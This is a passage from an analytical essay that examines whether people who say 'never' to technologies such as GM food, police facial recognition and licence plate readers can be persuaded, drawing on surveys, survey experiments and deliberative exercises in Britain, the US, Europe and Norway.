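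The final study offers the best evidence that the survey answers reflect something real. After 75 and 573 days, the researchers gave earlier participants a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. Participants used AI 42 per cent less for each standard deviation increase in their earlier moralisation score. Careless answers could not have predicted behaviour a year and a half later. But this reduction falls short of refusal. If the effect compounds, a person two standard deviations above the average would still have used AI about a third as much as the average participant. Declining to use AI is also different from wanting the law to stop everyone else from using it, which is what the prohibition question measures.

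### Do people mean it?

Scott et al. themselves had doubts about how firmly people held these views. Baron and Leshner had earlier found that people will set aside values they call absolute if the argument is strong enough. Many packaged foods in the United States also contain genetically modified maize or soya, so a good number of the absolutists were probably eating what they wanted to ban, perhaps without knowing it.

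Scott et al. therefore ran a pilot experiment with 355 online workers. One group rated the persuasiveness of ten arguments for genetic modification, including that it could prevent blindness caused by a lack of vitamin A, before answering the four questions. The other group answered the questions first. Absolute opposition was 29 per cent in the group that saw the arguments first and 35 per cent in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Scott et al. took this as a sign that arguments do not reliably shift absolutists, but the experiment was too small to settle the matter. If the groups were about equal in size, the result is compatible with no effect and also with a fall of around 16 points, which would mean that the arguments had persuaded nearly half of the absolutists.

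Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, thought the finding was an illusion. They called the absolutism "empty" because it consisted only of people's forecasts about themselves. People are often wrong about why they hold an opinion and how they would react to a situation they have never been in. The opponents in the survey believed that modified food was harmful and had few benefits, so the question required them to imagine a world they did not think possible. Gray and Schein suggested asking the same question about child prostitution. Almost everyone would want it banned however great the benefits, but their reason is that it harms children.

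They also reanalysed the survey data. Among absolutists, the belief that modified food is risky was the best predictor of support for legal restrictions, and it predicted that support more strongly than it did among non-absolutists (regression coefficients of 0.56 and 0.41). People who truly disregarded consequences should have shown the opposite pattern. (Much of the argument was about whether disgust or perceived harm mattered more. Gray and Schein put harm ahead by 24 to 1 across the whole sample, but they had squared regression coefficients, which misleads when two predictors overlap. A method that allows for the overlap gives a ratio of just under 4 to 1.)

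The three researchers behind the survey replied that they had never claimed that absolutists see no harm. A protected value is one that a person will not trade, and people may refuse to trade it because the harm seems so terrible. On this view, child prostitution is a clear case of absolutism, not a counterexample. They explained the strong link with perceived risk by arguing that people with strong moral convictions tend to adjust their factual beliefs to fit those convictions. Opposition to modified food may therefore lead people to believe in the risks, rather than result from that belief.

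The reply seems right about the definition, but it makes the question less useful to an institution. If the definition includes people who refuse to trade because the harm looks enormous, some absolutists might stop refusing if they learned that the harm was small. Nobody could show them that about child prostitution, but somebody might about police cameras. A resident who wrongly believes that the police keep a record of every face could sincerely say "never" and still drop her objection once she learned otherwise. So it matters a great deal whether beliefs about risk cause the opposition or result from it, and correlations from a single survey cannot settle that.

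Royzman and colleagues tested the question itself in five studies for *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* They concluded that most of the supposed absolutists did not understand the key statement, could not give a valid answer to it, or both. Absolutism fell to near zero once the researchers clarified the statement and screened out people who could not answer it validly. They also helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and useful, and a majority were willing to welcome the food in that world.

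This is the strongest evidence against the standard question. If clearer wording and a screen can remove almost everyone from a category, a survey without them is weak evidence of how many people belong in it. The 2025 figures of 81 to 93 per cent do not counter this criticism, because they come from much the same question. At most, the differences between those who said "never" and other opponents show that the question, though misunderstood, still identifies the people who feel most strongly.

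Yet the screening could also be too strict for some purposes. A man who thinks any government will eventually misuse police cameras may be unable to imagine them being low-risk. He can't really answer a question about what he would want if the risks were minor, so a strict screen would presumably exclude him. That is sensible if the aim is to count people who would hold to a moral rule regardless of consequences. But if the aim is to count fixed opponents, the screen excludes someone the police want to find, because nothing they can do will persuade him that the risk is small.

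The imagined safe world raises the same difficulty. A police force cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse the cameras. It can publish test results and accept outside inspection, but residents still have to decide whether to believe the findings. Some opponents would welcome the cameras in an ideal world but will keep opposing them in this one. Royzman and colleagues would be right that these people have no absolute moral objection, but the force would still be unable to satisfy them.

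### Changing an absolutist's mind

There is also evidence that some people can say "never", mean it, and then change their minds. In their 2019 talk, Inbar and colleagues reported an experiment that tested four messages on absolutist opponents of genetically engineered food. A moral counter-argument changed the minds of 31 per cent of them, compared with between 9 and 18 per cent for the other three messages, which were about safety, naturalness and "playing God".

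The slides give no sample size and no figure for absolutists who read no message. Some people change their answer when asked the same question again, so part of each percentage may be noise. If the groups were small, the ranking of the messages could be noise too. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that nearly a third of people who say they do not care about consequences will respond to a single argument of the right kind. If the American share of 53 per cent fell by that proportion, it would be about 37 per cent.

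The result fits the idea that a principled objection need not be fixed, since someone can challenge the reason behind it without mentioning costs or benefits. In the police case, someone might argue that officers have a duty to missing people as well as to passers-by. A resident who says that the police have no right to scan her might at least find this argument relevant, whereas a table of arrests doesn't address her objection.

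The experiment's results also don't fit well with either side of the dispute over absolutism. The message about safety should have done better if opponents were only confused about risks, as their critics suggest, and the moral argument should have done worse if opponents' values were really absolute. Many opponents may have had a real moral objection that they had never had to defend, and may have overestimated how firmly they held it. That would also explain why Baron and Leshner found that people gave way on protected values, while views moved little in the pilot, where most of the arguments seem to have been about risks and benefits.

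### What a "never" can tell a police force

Suppose a police force asks its residents the standard question, and 80 of them say live facial recognition should be illegal whatever the benefits and risks. The 80 probably include people who object to checks without suspicion and people who think every police statement is a lie. They quite possibly also include people who would drop their objection if they knew about data deletion. A few will have misread the question. The force can be fairly confident that most of the 80 feel strongly and that repeating the benefits won't persuade many of them, but it has no good grounds for concluding that any particular one of them can't be persuaded.

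Follow-up questions could reveal more. An interviewer could ask each person to explain the statement in their own words, which would catch misreadings without excluding people who understand the statement but don't believe its premise. The interviewer could then describe what the force can offer, such as a watchlist restricted to people wanted by the courts, and ask whether the person would still object. Asking again a few weeks later would show how many answers had changed, but a comparison group that heard no offers would be needed to tell how many would have changed anyway.

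The force should also ask supporters the reverse question, whether it should keep using the cameras however small the benefits and great the risks. The surveys of genetically modified food had no such item. Scott et al. counted everyone who did not oppose genetic engineering as a supporter, from the indifferent to those who would have backed it whatever its effects. A survey designed this way can identify inflexible people only among opponents, and an official who reads the results may conclude that only opponents have closed minds.

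## Objections that information or safeguards could meet: what surveys and experiments show

A police force that wants to know which opponents of its cameras it could satisfy can run a survey experiment in which it tells some residents a fact about the cameras. It can also describe a different scheme, perhaps one with a shorter watchlist or a judge's approval for each deployment. Or it can ask opponents directly what would change their minds.

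These tests identify different people. Information can win over only people with information-dependent objections, and only if they trust the source. Changing the scheme identifies people with conditional objections, but they may assume that a safeguard described on paper will work in practice. Asking people directly is the cheapest test and can cover offers that nobody has drafted yet, but like the "never" question, it relies on people's predictions about themselves.

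### Licence plate readers in the United States

*What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, published in September 2026 by the National Policing Institute, an American research organisation, reports a survey that used all three tests. The survey asked 1,435 adults about automated licence plate readers (ALPR), cameras that log the number plates of passing cars so that officers can search for a vehicle. Like live facial recognition, the cameras check everybody to find a few people. In the sample, 54.4 per cent opposed police using the cameras in their community, 34.6 per cent supported it and 11 per cent were undecided.

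Those figures may not be reliable. Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition*, an article on a news site for police officers, reports that participants opted in online and that the Institute weighted them to match the census on age, sex and race or ethnicity. This weighting would not correct the results if people who worry about surveillance were more willing to take part. A poll by the research company CivicScience found the opposite, with 43 per cent in support and 36 per cent opposed, so it is unclear whether most Americans oppose the cameras. Comparisons between one use and another are probably more reliable, since the same participants answered both questions.

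Acceptance of the cameras depended heavily on their purpose. While 88.3 per cent of the sample accepted them for finding missing or abducted children, 17.7 per cent accepted them for monitoring protests. More than half (54.4 per cent) opposed the cameras in general, but only 11.7 per cent did not accept them for finding children. At least 42.7 per cent of the sample (54.4 minus 11.7), or nearly four in five of the opponents, must therefore have opposed the cameras in general but accepted them for finding children.

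Not all of these respondents should be counted as winnable. A plate reader logs every car that passes, and the purpose is decided only when an officer searches the log. Someone can approve of a search for a missing child and still not want the log to exist. According to Police1, 21 per cent said that the police should not collect data unconnected to a crime at all. By the same arithmetic, at least 9 per cent of the sample said this and also accepted the cameras for finding children. They may have considered each question separately. Or they may want a camera that checks each plate against a short list and deletes the record at once, which is roughly what live facial recognition does with faces. In that case their objection is conditional, and the police could meet it.

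The Institute also tested accurate but one-sided messages, which shifted policy preferences by −4.4 and +3.0 percentage points. Suppose it divided its participants equally between two messages and no message. Each group would have had about 478 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups would have been about 6 points either way. Both shifts could then be chance, but true effects of nine or ten points would fit the results too. (The opt-in sample does less harm here, provided that chance decided who saw what.)

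A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If one person in ten held a false belief about the cameras, and half of them switched from opposition to support on learning the truth, support would rise by five points, about the size of shift that the Institute called small. Also, a one-sided message is an argument, but the woman who thinks the police keep a record of every face needs a correction.

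The Institute concluded that "messaging does not move these views but governance does", but it tested the two differently. It measured whether messages changed participants' answers, whereas for governance it asked participants to predict how their own support would change. Participants picked the safeguards that would most raise their confidence, most often independent external audits (41.8 per cent). Then 57.5 per cent said their support would increase if their local police adopted the safeguards they had picked, and 2.9 per cent said it would fall. A fair comparison would have described cameras with audits to one random group and cameras without audits to another, and asked both groups whether they supported the cameras.

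It is also unclear how many of the 57.5 per cent were opponents. Supporters and undecided people made up 45.6 per cent of the sample. If all of them said their support would rise, the remaining 11.9 points came from opponents, or 22 per cent of all opponents. That is the minimum, and the true share could be as high as every opponent. A woman who moves from strong to mild opposition has also increased her support, but she would still vote no.

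A question about cameras already in place provides better evidence that many opponents would accept cameras with limits. Police1 reports that 44.8 per cent wanted agencies to keep using them with new restrictions, 15.6 per cent wanted no change, and a third wanted the programmes ended. So nearly two in five opponents, at a minimum, did not ask to end the programmes, though some of them may have been resigned to the cameras rather than content with them. Trust in the police did not rule out opposition, since 31.6 per cent of those who rated their department in the top third for fairness and respect were still opposed.

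### Facial recognition in Britain

British surveys find much higher support. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports 64 per cent in support and 11 per cent opposed, including only 4 per cent strongly opposed. Researchers invited a random sample of 9,676 people in England and Wales from a panel recruited by address, and got usable answers from 3,920 in January 2025. This is a far better sample than the American one, although six in ten of the people invited are missing from it.

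How many people refuse depends a good deal on what they are refusing. The same people, in one sitting, gave these answers:

| What the Home Office asked about | Share refusing |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing generally | 11% |
| A van that scans passers-by for suspects | 8% |
| The same van in an area with little crime | 15% |
| The same van in an area with a lot of crime | 3% |
| The same van, for any of 12 listed offences | 3% |
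| A van that scans passers-by for vulnerable people | 5% |

The share answering "never" changed from 3 to 15 per cent depending on whether an area was described as having much crime. The two kinds of area appeared together in a grid, which makes people more likely to contrast them, so the gap might have been smaller if separate random groups had been asked about each. Acceptance also varied by place, with 81 per cent accepting the cameras at airports and 37 per cent on residential streets. Futurescot reported that support in an independent survey in Scotland rose from 66 to 72 per cent when people considered specific uses.

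The Home Office's questionnaire also makes its finding that 88 per cent thought the van acceptable look stronger than it is. It offered three degrees of acceptance (always, usually and sometimes) but only one of refusal. Someone who would allow the cameras only during a terrorist siege would have to tick "sometimes" and would be counted in the 88 per cent. Before the general question on support, everyone had also ticked items from a list of eight benefits and then from a list of twelve concerns. The lists had already prompted them to think about both, though it is hard to say which way this pushed their answers.

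In the survey, 306 people said that the van was never acceptable. When they were asked next for which of the twelve offences it would be acceptable, 54 per cent ticked murder, 52 per cent terrorism and 49 per cent sexual violence. Thirty per cent chose "none" and 7 per cent were unsure. So about 63 per cent named an exception immediately after saying "never", without anyone arguing with them.

This is good evidence that a general "never" overstates how firm people are, although the wording of the question encouraged exceptions. "For which offences do you think this would be acceptable?" assumes that there are some, and a cooperative person will look for one to tick. The 30 per cent figure also has a margin of error of about six points either way. On the other hand, only the type of offence varied, and some of those who still objected might have changed their minds if offered a different condition,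 such as independent authorisation.

Ticking "murder" means agreeing to a scheme in which the police watchlist contains only people wanted for murder. Current practice is very different. Liberty reports that every Metropolitan Police deployment in 2025 used a list of between 14,919 and 16,883 people, with almost no variation between parts of London. A force that quoted the 63 per cent while using such a list would be claiming support from people who had agreed to a different scheme.

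Liberty's position shows that the same objector can be movable on one use of a technology and fixed on another. It wants a general ban on live facial recognition, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people, or suspects in listed crimes that carry at least four years in prison. These exceptions may be its second choice, since it also complained that the government's consultation never asked whether the police should use the technology at all. But it rules out use at protests entirely, because it considers the damage to free expression and assembly there "too great to justify any use". Most of the public disagrees, as 64 per cent of the Home Office's respondents thought protests an acceptable place for the cameras. Officials counting fixed opponents therefore have to count them separately for each use.

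Other surveys in 2025 used different wording and found similar levels of support. In February, an online survey of 3,216 people for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found 63 per cent comfortable with police use of facial recognition and 18 per cent uncomfortable. *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* reports a June survey of over 2,000 adults by King's College London researchers working with Liberty. POST describes the survey's results as similar to the Home Office's. This agreement is reassuring because Liberty campaigns against the technology and the Home Office promotes it. The King's researchers asked opponents what might win them over and supporters what might make them reconsider.

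Similar headlines can leave out many conditions. In polling that Liberty published, more than four in ten people said that the police should use the technology only once there were laws to regulate it. Many of them would presumably choose "tend to support" if that were the closest option. Sometimes the question already includes the condition. Biometric Update's *UK citizens say the police should be using AI* reports that 61.3 per cent of 10,114 people supported AI in policing provided it came with strong accountability, oversight and safeguards. A police force cannot tell from this how many people would support it without those protections, or how much the protections increase support.

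Results differ again when a question poses a trade-off. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports that 53 per cent would accept some loss of privacy in public if it helped the police catch more criminals, while 24 per cent put privacy first even if that made criminals harder to catch. That 24 per cent is about twice the share that opposed facial recognition in the Home Office's survey, so some of them presumably support the cameras anyway. Results also depend on how answers are scored. As the ICO points out, the Ada Lovelace Institute counted any score from 5 to 10 on a ten-point scale as "comfortable" in 2019, so its 67 per cent for the use of facial recognition on CCTV footage included people just below the middle.

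People can also want a safeguard without making it a condition of their support. In the ICO's survey, 70 per cent agreed that the police should tell the public when and where they use live facial recognition. When the ICO pointed out that some people might then cover their faces or avoid the area, 61 per cent put effectiveness ahead of transparency. A force that assumed all of the 70 per cent would object to unannounced cameras would have misjudged many of them. The survey also found that 61 per cent wanted the police to involve the local community in some way before using the technology, while 32 per cent thought officers needed neither its approval nor its input.

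Police forces publish accuracy figures more readily than other information, but the ICO's results suggest that these figures would do little to make people more comfortable with police use of facial recognition. Among people who thought the technology accurate, 83 per cent were comfortable with police use, compared with 30 per cent of those who thought it inaccurate. However, only 13 per cent of the sample thought it inaccurate. If the police convinced all of them, and their comfort rose to 83 per cent, comfort in the whole sample would rise by about 7 points (13 per cent of 53). This estimate assumes that the doubts cause the discomfort and not the reverse. It also leaves out the 36 per cent who took no side on accuracy. Figures might reassure them, or might start them thinking about errors.

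### Changing one thing at a time

Changing one feature of a scheme in an experiment can also change people's beliefs about its other features. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compared three kinds of traffic surveillance in China, Europe and the United States: conventional cameras, cameras with AI, and cameras with AI plus public shaming. Shaming happens after the surveillance, so it should not affect how capable the cameras seem. Yet Europeans' average rating of the system's capability was 4.18 with AI alone and 3.74 with shaming added, and Americans' was 4.08 and 3.76. Chinese ratings hardly differed (5.03 and 4.89). Apparently, people who dislike a scheme also think its technology is less capable.

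A safeguard could also change what people believe about a technology. If support for cameras rises when a police force adds a judge's approval, some residents may have had a conditional objection that the approval met. Others may have had an information-dependent objection and changed their minds because the mention of a judge made the cameras sound more reliable. The experiment would not separate these groups unless it also asked what people believed about the cameras.

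In the same study, Chinese participants accepted AI cameras more than Europeans did by 1.04 standard deviations, and the gap grew to 1.76 when shaming was added. A feature that greatly reduces support in one country may reduce it much less in another, so a British police force should be careful about relying on American findings about number plates.

Researchers can also vary the institutional setting. In a preregistered experiment with 4,200 respondents, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025, *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*) did this for police uses of AI and measured trust and support. This design suits the study of objections based on distrust of the institution, which changing the cameras would not reveal.

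A *conjoint experiment* varies several features at once. Each participant chooses between pairs of schemes whose features, such as the size of the watchlist, who authorises a deployment and how long footage is kept, are set at random. From thousands of these choices, the researcher can estimate how much each feature adds to a scheme's chance of being chosen, which helps a force decide which safeguard to offer first. But choosing the less bad of two schemes doesn't mean accepting it, so the researcher also needs to ask participants whether they would support either one. The estimates are also averages, so they show little about how many people an offer could win over.

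### An invented example

Suppose a police force surveys 1,000 residents about live facial recognition and 400 oppose it. The force randomly divides the residents into two groups of 500, with 200 opponents in each, and surveys everyone again a month later. Before the second survey, one group reads that a judge will have to approve every deployment, while the control group reads nothing new.

| | Offer group | Control group |
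|---|---|---|
| Opposed in the first survey | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, no longer opposed a month later | 70 | 30 |
| Not opposed in the first survey | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, opposed a month later | 45 | 30 |
| Total opposed a month later | 175 | 200 |

The control group had 200 opponents before and 200 after, but 60 people changed sides, 30 in each direction. Some misread a question, some never had much of a view, and some saw a story on the news. Without this group, the force would see that 70 of the 200 opponents who received the offer dropped their objection, and would announce that the judge had won over 35 per cent of them. But about 15 per cent would have dropped it anyway. The offer accounts for the other 20 percentage points, or about 40 people, and with groups this small the true effect could easily be anywhere from 12 to 28 points.

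The offer may also have put some people off. Among residents who did not oppose the cameras at first, 15 per cent of the offer group were opposed a month later, compared with 10 per cent of the control group. A difference that small could be due to chance, or perhaps the offer alarmed 15 people who had not thought of the cameras as something that needs a judge. Winning over 40 opponents while turning 15 other residents against the cameras reduces opposition by 25 people in a group of 500, or 5 percentage points. If the force had surveyed each group only once, after the offer, it would have seen the 5-point difference but not the two opposite changes that produced it.

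Even the 20 points are not the share of opponents whom the judge won over. Call that share *w*. Some other opponents might have drifted out of opposition by themselves but stayed in it because the offer annoyed them. Call their share *h*. The two groups reveal only the difference:

*w* − *h* = 35% − 15% = 20%

If the offer annoyed nobody, *h* is zero and *w* is 20 per cent. *h* could be at most 15 per cent, the share of opponents in the control group who dropped their opposition, and *w* would then be 35 per cent. The offer of a judge therefore won over between 40 and 70 of the 200 opponents, before allowing for sampling error. A bigger sample would not narrow that range, because the force cannot observe what each person would have said in the other group.

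Rating scales make the problem worse. An average rise of 0.2 on a seven-point scale might mean that one person in five moved up a point, or that one in thirty moved from 1 to 7.

The force knows only that the 130 people in the offer group who opposed the cameras in both surveys said no after hearing one offer. Some might accept a shorter watchlist, and a few would probably have answered differently on another day, as people in the control group did. The force could test other offers with them, but the more often it asks, the more of them will say yes once by chance.

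### What people say would change their minds

If the force had simply asked its opponents in the first survey whether a judge's approval would change their minds, and 55 per cent had said yes, it would have expected far more converts than the 20 to 35 per cent it got. Those numbers are invented too, but there are good reasons to expect more people to say they would change their minds than actually do. Saying yes is easy and sounds reasonable. A resident who says it may picture a judge who turns down weak applications, and then read in the local paper that the judge has approved every one. The question also focuses her attention on authorisation, and a month later she may be worrying about children on the watchlist instead.

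The ICO surveyed people about officers photographing a person with a phone to find out who they are. At first, 17 per cent were uncomfortable with this. Participants then read a fuller description with safeguards, including that officers would explain their grounds and that the image would not be saved, and 20 per cent were uncomfortable. Later they read about the limited circumstances in which officers could use the technology, such as when a suspect refuses to give their details. This time the ICO asked how the information affected their comfort, and 52 per cent said they felt more comfortable, while 7 per cent felt less comfortable.

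The ICO's measurements of discomfort before and after showed no visible benefit from the safeguards, but 52 per cent of people reported an improvement when asked to judge their own reaction. These results are hard to compare because the later information may have been more reassuring, the first two questions described the practice differently, and there was no control group. But the ICO reported that comfort had improved without measuring it again, so that finding relies only on people's own judgement of how their reaction had changed.

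Much of the improvement may also have come from people who needed little reassurance. In the age groups over 45, which had been more comfortable to begin with, 27 to 32 per cent said they felt "much more comfortable", compared with 16 per cent of those aged 18 to 25. If the same pattern held for licence plate readers, many of the 57.5 per cent who said they would be more supportive already supported them.

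People's forecasts can also overstate their refusal. Most of the 306 who said "never" to the Home Office's van in answer to a general question made an exception when shown a list of offences. Others probably overstate their willingness when an official offers them a specific concession. In both cases, people may be going along with whatever they are asked.

A police force could avoid this problem by testing a safeguard that exists, so that residents judge how it works in practice. It could introduce judicial approval in some districts before others, choose the order at random, and survey the same residents before and after. That would be slow, and an opponent in a district that has to wait might reasonably ask why.

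## What deliberation does to opposition: exercises on surveillance and AI

A survey experiment might show a resident one sentence about a judge and ask for her answer a minute later. A deliberative exercise gives her a briefing to read, experts to question, and a day or several weekends with people who disagree with her. Officials can't easily attribute a refusal at the end to a mistaken belief about data storage, and if she says yes, she has at least heard the case against. Many researchers therefore treat a view held after learning and discussion as better evidence of consent or refusal than a first answer.

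Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) defend this idea in *DeliberationBench*. They use the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, as a standard for judging whether AI chatbots change people's political views in an acceptable way. They argue that people who disagree about which way opinion ought to move can still agree that such a poll moves it fairly. Participants also meet facts and objections they would otherwise have missed, and when they change their minds, it is mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse.

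The point about missing facts is strong for facial recognition, since so few people know much about it. The point about reasons is closer to an assumption, because a person might also change her answer to fit in with the others at her table. Some first answers contain knowledge that no briefing supplies. In *The Citizens' Biometrics Council*, Peppin (2021) quotes a young Black man who feared that the technology would reinforce a pattern in which people like him "get stopped for no reason". Expert talks might have helped him state that fear more precisely, but he already had evidence for it when he arrived.

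### Surveillance in nine countries

The largest of these surveillance exercises was SurPRISE, a research project funded by the European Union. Between January and March 2014, it held twelve "citizen summits" in nine countries, with about 1,800 participants. Each country considered two of three technologies. One was smart CCTV, which matches camera images to known images in a database and so comes close to live facial recognition. The others were smartphone location tracking and deep packet inspection, which reads the content of internet traffic.

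*Developing the Citizen Summit Method* (Dibb, Ball and Degli Esposti, 2025) describes the two British summits, which 214 people attended in a Birmingham hotel. A market research company recruited them, some in a shopping centre, to match the national profile on age, gender, ethnicity, education and occupation. The organisers posted them an information booklet beforehand and gave each a £100 voucher for coming. For each technology, participants watched a short film, answered questions on a keypad, talked for 45 minutes at tables of eight or nine, and then answered more questions.

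The project's best-known finding is that people did not trade privacy for security. Governments often assume that citizens will accept an intrusive technology if it works well enough. But according to SurPRISE's *Final publishable summary report*, participants who saw a technology as both intrusive and effective were generally no more willing to accept it. Deep packet inspection was the only exception.

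This result means only that the project found little sign of people accepting intrusion in exchange for effectiveness. The same analysis found that people accepted a technology more if they thought it effective and less if they thought it intrusive, as one would expect if they were weighing the two against each other. But participants tended to argue that the more intrusive a technology was, the less effective it might be, and people who think that have no reason to accept more intrusion for the sake of effectiveness.

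Trust in the security agencies also predicted acceptance. Dibb and colleagues conclude that trust, rather than privacy or security, is crucial in shaping whether people support digital surveillance. The project's own report is more cautious and lists perceived effectiveness and intrusiveness as "highly relevant" alongside trust. It also found that agencies seemed more trustworthy when they used a more acceptable technology, so the influence ran both ways.

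Trust was not a precondition for acceptance among the British participants either. In Birmingham, 68 per cent thought the intrusiveness of smart CCTV was justified, but only 30 per cent agreed that the agencies using it were trustworthy, and only 16 per cent that they did not abuse their power. At least 38 per cent (68 minus 30) therefore accepted the intrusion without agreeing that the agencies were trustworthy. Some of them were probably neutral rather than distrustful. Still, people may accept police cameras without first trusting the police, and their acceptance does not show that they do.

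Familiarity with the technologies made no difference to acceptance, and neither did education, income or, in general, how threatened people felt. A leaflet explaining how the cameras work may therefore do little to increase support, although being familiar with a technology is not the same as knowing the particular fact that an objection depends on.

After a day of discussion, 30 per cent of the British participants said they had become more negative about surveillance technologies and 15 per cent more positive. The share concerned about their own privacy rose from 35 to 69 per cent. Yet 80 per cent still thought that smart CCTV improved national security. *Beyond the security paradox* (Pavone, Kirstie and colleagues, 2017) reports that across all nine countries, 59 per cent of participants wanted routine use of such technologies and 67 per cent thought they were eroding privacy, so at least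 a quarter must have held both views.

Many of these people seem to have supported surveillance on certain conditions. Those that recurred across the countries included a European regulator, openness about purposes, operation by public authorities only, and an opt-in wherever possible. Police forces that use live facial recognition could meet some of these. But participants also wanted surveillance to target specific people once there was reasonable evidence against them, and cameras that scan every passer-by cannot do that.

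It is much harder to tell how the initial opponents' views changed. The 15 per cent who became more positive may include opponents who changed their minds, supporters who became more enthusiastic, or both. Each table also had to agree on its recommendation, and the facilitators' job was to steer it towards consensus, so a lone participant who wanted no smart cameras could not put that in the recommendation unless the others agreed. The organisers sensibly provided postcards for recording dissent privately, but these cannot show how many dissenters there were.

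### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute ran a much longer exercise, the Citizens' Biometrics Council, with 50 people from the Bristol and Manchester areas. Between February and October, they took part in 60 hours of workshops, first in person and then, because of the pandemic, online. Recruiters looked for variety in attitudes to the use of data, as well as in age, ethnicity, disability, class and other characteristics. Members questioned police strategists, developers, regulators and campaigners, and then had to say which uses of biometric technologies were acceptable.

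Members produced about 30 recommendations. Peppin warns against reading these as a consensus, because members drew them up in several small groups to capture the whole range of their ideas. Many would suit a police force that wants to use facial recognition within limits. These include new legislation, an independent body with powers to license uses and punish abuses, better data security, and no large-scale rollout until the law is in place. On crime prevention, members recorded "mixed views". They wrote that watching crowds outside a railway station "seems ok", but that police body cameras using biometrics were not acceptable, because they disproportionately affect Black people and other ethnic minorities.

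Other recommendations would rule out the cameras. One rejects any biometric technology that does not have informed consent "at the heart of its design", a condition live facial recognition cannot meet. Members knew that an opt-out would undermine police uses, and some thought broad public approval could replace individual consent where safety was at stake.

A condition can also amount to a refusal if nobody can meet it. In one recommendation the members asked for 99 per cent accuracy in police uses, and in another they said the technology "needs to be 100% accurate". No system will ever meet the second standard. Whether one could meet the first depends on what the members meant. If they meant that the software may wrongly flag one face in a hundred, the standard would have allowed about 565 false alerts from the 56,534 faces that Cambridgeshire Police scanned in Peterborough, where the system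 produced only ten alerts. If they meant that 99 alerts in a hundred must be correct, a single error among those ten would have breached it.

Accuracy may not have been the members' main worry. Some speakers asked them to imagine a system that never made mistakes, which would be a more powerful surveillance tool. Most members thought that perfect accuracy would make little difference and that such a system would still need safeguards, since they had objections besides error rates.

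The Ada Lovelace Institute, which chose the Council's evidence and speakers, had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019. Members might not have asked for a delay if the Home Office had run the workshops. An expert oversight group advised on balance, and a separate firm evaluated the process. The Birmingham summits offer more reassurance, because participants at one table had also asked for clear legislation and an independent regulator six years earlier, with different organisers and a different briefing.

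In November 2022 the organisers went back to the Council's members to show them a response to their recommendations, which few deliberative exercises attempt. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had drafted guidance on biometric data with those recommendations in mind. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) reports that 30 of the 50 members discussed the ICO's plans in three online workshops lasting more than five hours in total.

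This came close to testing whether people who state conditions are satisfied when an institution tries to meet them. Members welcomed the guidance, and many found it reassuring that it covered bias, consent and transparency. But they doubted that the ICO had the powers or the staff to enforce it, and 25 of 29 said that binding rules mattered more than guidance. Many still wanted legislation, and many still worried about consent. By the end, many called themselves "on the fence" or said they had mixed feelings.

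So a weaker version of what people had asked for earned goodwill but did not resolve their objections, at least in this group. This does not show that their objections were fixed, because the ICO could not offer the law they had asked for in 2020. The 30 may also have been the more hopeful members. Thirty-two had agreed to return, and although the other 18 may have been busy, anyone who thought the exercise a waste of time would have had little reason to come back.

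### AI in Norwegian public services

The clearest measurements come from Norway. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) ran a deliberative poll on three government uses of AI: helping to decide where to settle refugees, which prisoners to release on parole, and which people on sick leave the welfare agency should invite to a meeting about returning to work.

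The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), reports that 207 people took part from a random sample of 24,001, or fewer than one in a hundred. They resembled other Norwegians by most measures, but 61 per cent had higher education, compared with 36 per cent of those who did not take part. In June and September 2022, 118 of them read a briefing, discussed the subject in small groups, and put questions to experts. The other 89, the control group, only answered the surveys.

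Everyone rated each use from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral. The last column shows how much more the deliberators' average rose than the control group's.

| Use of AI | Deliberators, before | Deliberators, after | Controls, before | Controls, after | Extra rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | 0.88 |
| Inviting people on sick leave | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | 0.80 |
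| Granting parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.97 |

In the researchers' regression model, which handles missing answers differently, the effects are between 0.85 and 1.00 points, with a margin of error of about half a point. These are large effects for a one-day event. On parole, the average participant went from mild opposition to mild support, while the control group's views hardly changed.

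The Birmingham participants reported a shift in the opposite direction. The difference might come from the subject, since refugee placement doesn't involve surveillance of the public. Timing could also matter, because the British summits took place within a year of Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance. Measurement could also explain part of the difference, because the British figures rely on people's own accounts of how their views had changed. Whatever the reason, a police force that commissions a deliberative poll on its cameras should not count on gaining support from it, especially since smart CCTV in Birmingham is a closer parallel than refugee placement in Norway.

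Strong opposition did not disappear in Norway. After deliberating, at least one person still gave each of the three uses the lowest possible score. The published figures do not say how many people did so, but they do set a limit. For parole, the average was 4.49 and the standard deviation 1.44. Everyone who scores 1 is about 3.5 points below the average, and if there were many such people, the scores would be more spread out than they were. A standard inequality gives the largest possible share:

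share scoring 1 ≤ 1.44² ÷ (1.44² + 3.49²) ≈ 14.5%

Of the 117 people who answered, between one and 16 very strongly opposed AI in parole decisions after hearing the case for it. The same calculation gives a maximum of 31 before the event. Strong opposition may therefore have halved, stayed the same or grown.

### Exercises on AI policy and AI agents

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, applied his method to AI regulation in the United States. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make or inform decisions about people, for example in work, healthcare and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

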